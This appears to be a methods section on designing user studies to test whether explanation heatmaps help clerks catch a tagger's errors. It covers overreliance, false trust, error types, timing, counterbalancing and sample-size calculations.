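### Eighty right predictions and twenty wrong ones

Suppose clerks judge 100 labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With the heatmap, they accept 95% of the right labels, up from 90% without it, and 75% of the wrong ones, up from 60%.

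| | Without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right labels rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 8 | 5 |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 81 |

The heatmap has increased overreliance. Accepted errors rise from 12 to 15, which matters because finding errors is the clerks' job. Correct judgements also rise, from 80 to 81, so reporting only accuracy would make the heatmap look like a small success.

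Someone who accepted every label without reading would also make 80 correct judgements. This baseline is easy to calculate and should be in every report. In the image studies that Müller reviewed, people with heatmaps usually did no better than the model alone.

With the heatmap, readers needlessly reject four fewer correct labels but accept three more errors, so it does harm overall if accepting an error is more than 4/3 as bad as a needless rejection. If rechecking a correct label takes a minute, the heatmap does harm overall when an accepted error takes more than 80 seconds to fix later, and a wrong party in a contract would be far worse than that.

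### Measuring whether trust is warranted

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how often people's acceptance of a model's answer was misplaced. They define false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

For the clerks, false trust rises from 12/84, or 14.3%, to 15/91, or 16.5%.

The study tested written explanations rather than heatmaps. People with a high-school education judged a language model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four questions were the same for everyone, so differences between displays couldn't come from easier questions. The other four varied, so the result didn't depend on a few hand-picked questions.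 Each of the five displays had 25 participants.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

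Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument for the answer did raise acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%. But by their formula, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The summary and the two-sided explanation both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

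The differences may also be due to chance. Each figure in the wrong-answer column is based on about 100 judgements, four from each of 25 people. The standard error of a difference between two such figures is about 7 points, and the largest improvement over the answer alone is 7.3 points.

The design is still a good model for a heatmap test because it reports acceptance separately for right and wrong predictions. False trust is a useful addition, but it can't replace those two rates because it depends on how many predictions are wrong. If only 20% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, false trust for the answer alone would have been 18.3% instead of 47.3%.

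#### Why satisfaction and trust can't replace performance

Palod and colleagues also asked after each question whether the explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided argument in favour got the most positive ratings, at 83.0%, so a designer who chose by ratings would have picked the display with which people accepted the most wrong answers. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may be harder to follow.

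People are also poor judges of their own work. In Lai and Tan's experiment, only about 42% of participants accurately estimated how many reviews they had judged correctly. Ratings can show whether clerks will want to use a display, and comments may reveal a confusing legend. Overall trust ratings are harder to use, because more trust is an improvement only if people accept more correct labels without accepting more wrong ones.

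### Missed names, wrong boundaries and wrong types

A tagger can give a name the wrong type, mark too many or too few words, or miss the name. *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (Greinacher and Horn, 2018) reports how often these errors occurred with a tagger that marked people and companies in German news. The tagger labelled 57.8% of cases correctly. Another 29.8% were missed names, 7.8% had the wrong boundaries, 3.1% had the wrong type and 1.5% were labels on words that needed none.

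Missed names made up 71% of this tagger's errors, so a test that shows readers only labelled names would leave out most of the errors they need to find. A random sample of 20 errors would contain about 14 missed names, four wrong boundaries and one wrong type. Wrong types would be too rare to measure, so the designer should sample each kind of error separately and report a result for each.

When a name has a label, the experiment should ask separately whether the type is right and whether the boundaries are right. If the tagger marks only "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" and calls it a person, "Is this label right?" has no clear answer, because the type is right but the boundaries are wrong. Asking readers to correct the label is better still, because the correction shows whether they noticed the problem and knew how to fix it.

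Suppose the tagger labels "Jordan" O in the treaty sentence, so the name has no mark to click. The experiment can ask about it in two ways:

- An open search comes first. Readers see the text with the tagger's labels and the instruction "Mark any person or place that the model missed." They can click any word to see its heatmap, including words without a label. The results are the share of missed names they find and the number of words they mark wrongly.
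- A direct question follows, on different texts. The software outlines some unlabelled words and asks, "The model treated these words as not a name. Is that right?" Half of the readers also see a heatmap of the margin between O and the best name label. Many of the outlined words should be correctly unlabelled, such as a capitalised "Treaty", or the outline itself would reveal the answer.

Only the open search resembles real use. The direct question shows whether the heatmap would help a reader who had been led to the right word. If readers do well on the direct question but badly in the search, a list of doubtful unlabelled words might solve the problem, but better shades won't.

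Experts seem to handle these errors differently. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 clinicians mark medical terms in patients' notes for about eight hours each. When software filled in some terms beforehand, the clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more hesitant to fix wrong boundaries and added fewer missing terms. In exit surveys they said they had been thorough, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the change.

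In Greinacher and Horn's study of 66 participants who had never done such work, suggestions that were correct half of the time reduced the number of names they missed by 36%. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because suggestions supply many names that people would have overlooked while making them search less for the rest. Neither study included a heatmap, but they suggest that a heatmap test should keep the tagger's labels the same in every version and count the names that readers add themselves.

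### Comprehension questions and time

If the heatmap doesn't improve decisions, the designer needs to know whether readers understood it. A few questions about the treaty sentence would show this:

- Which word's label do these shades explain?
- Which word counted most in favour of "place"?
- Did "signed" favour "place" or "person"?
- What does it mean that "the" has no colour?

All four questions have correct answers, unlike a rating of how important a word seemed. They should come after the decisions or go to a separate group of readers, because a question about "signed" would make readers look at verbs in the next sentence.

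Practice examples can affect decisions too. Lai and Tan showed every participant three sample reviews before the task. One was a fake review with many highlights on "my", and one participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suspect that the benefit of heatmaps shown without a label depended on these examples. Every group in an experiment should therefore see the same practice texts and correct answers.

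Only 14.7% of the studies in Müller's review measured how long people took. If the clerks needed 9 seconds per label without the heatmap and 12 with it, 100 labels would take 15 minutes without it and 20 with it, or five more minutes for the single extra correct judgement. The average time per correct judgement would rise from 11.3 seconds to 14.8.

Average times can hide large differences between people. Greinacher and Horn's participants needed 8.2 seconds per correct name on their own. Suggestions that were right half the time saved them about 1.7 seconds, but the saving varied widely. A report of the test should give the median and range across readers, and the times should include time spent opening heatmaps.

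### Order, repeated judgements and sample size

People get faster with practice and careless when tired. If everyone works first without the heatmap and then with it, the results mix these changes with the heatmap's effect. Greinacher and Horn divided the work into four blocks and alternated between blocks with and without suggestions.

Each clerk can judge two sets of texts, A and B, one with the heatmap and one without. One group of clerks sees the heatmap for A and the other sees it for B, and half of each group starts with the heatmap. No clerk should judge the same text twice, because the first judgement would influence the second. This design needs fewer people than giving each clerk only one display, because it compares each clerk's judgements with and without the heatmap.

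Testing several displays on the same people fails if one display changes how they treat the next. A clerk who learns from the heatmaps that the tagger relies on full stops will still know this after the heatmaps are removed, and someone who has seen random shades may stop trusting real ones. It is therefore better to use separate groups to test random shades and shades from another prediction.

The number of judgements needed depends on the difference that the designer hopes to detect. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, a common approximation is

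n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent judgements per display that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the clerks, it gives:

| Measure | Without and with the heatmap | Judgements needed per display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 60% and 75% | 150 |
| Right labels accepted | 90% and 95% | 430 |
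| All judgements correct | 80% and 81% | 24,600 |

Overall accuracy is almost useless as the main measure here, because even with thousands of judgements it would probably show no significant difference if the heatmap made readers miss more errors.

Judgements by the same clerk aren't independent, since some clerks accept nearly every label. If each clerk judges m wrong labels and the correlation between two of these judgements is ρ, the designer should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 wrong labels per clerk and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 150 judgements needed for each display become 435, which requires about 22 clerks per display if each clerk sees only one display. A small pilot can provide a rough value for ρ.

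The same problem applies to texts. If every clerk judges the same 20 errors, recruiting more clerks won't show whether the result holds for other errors, so it is better to give each clerk a different sample from a larger pool. A mixed model like the one for the importance ratings can then adjust for each reader and each text.

Making several comparisons also increases the risk of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Schuff describes the simplest correction, which divides the level by the number of comparisons, giving 1% for each of the five. Choosing one main comparison beforehand avoids most of this problem.

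### Finding the cause of a bad result

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept more labels, right and wrong alike | Any colour reassures them, or these particular shades look convincing | Random shades: if acceptance rises as much, colour alone is enough |
| Readers name the wrong word as the strongest | They misread the shade, or they doubt that the word mattered | Ask which word is darkest, then which word mattered to the model |
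| Readers understand the heatmap but judge labels no better | The scores don't describe the model, or they do but don't reveal errors | Mask the top words together and compare the change with the scores |
| Readers find fewer missed names | The shades draw attention away, or opening heatmaps uses up the time | Repeat the search without a time limit |
| The benefit appears only late in the session | Readers learned to use the heatmap, or learned the tagger's habits | Remove the heatmap for a final set of new texts |
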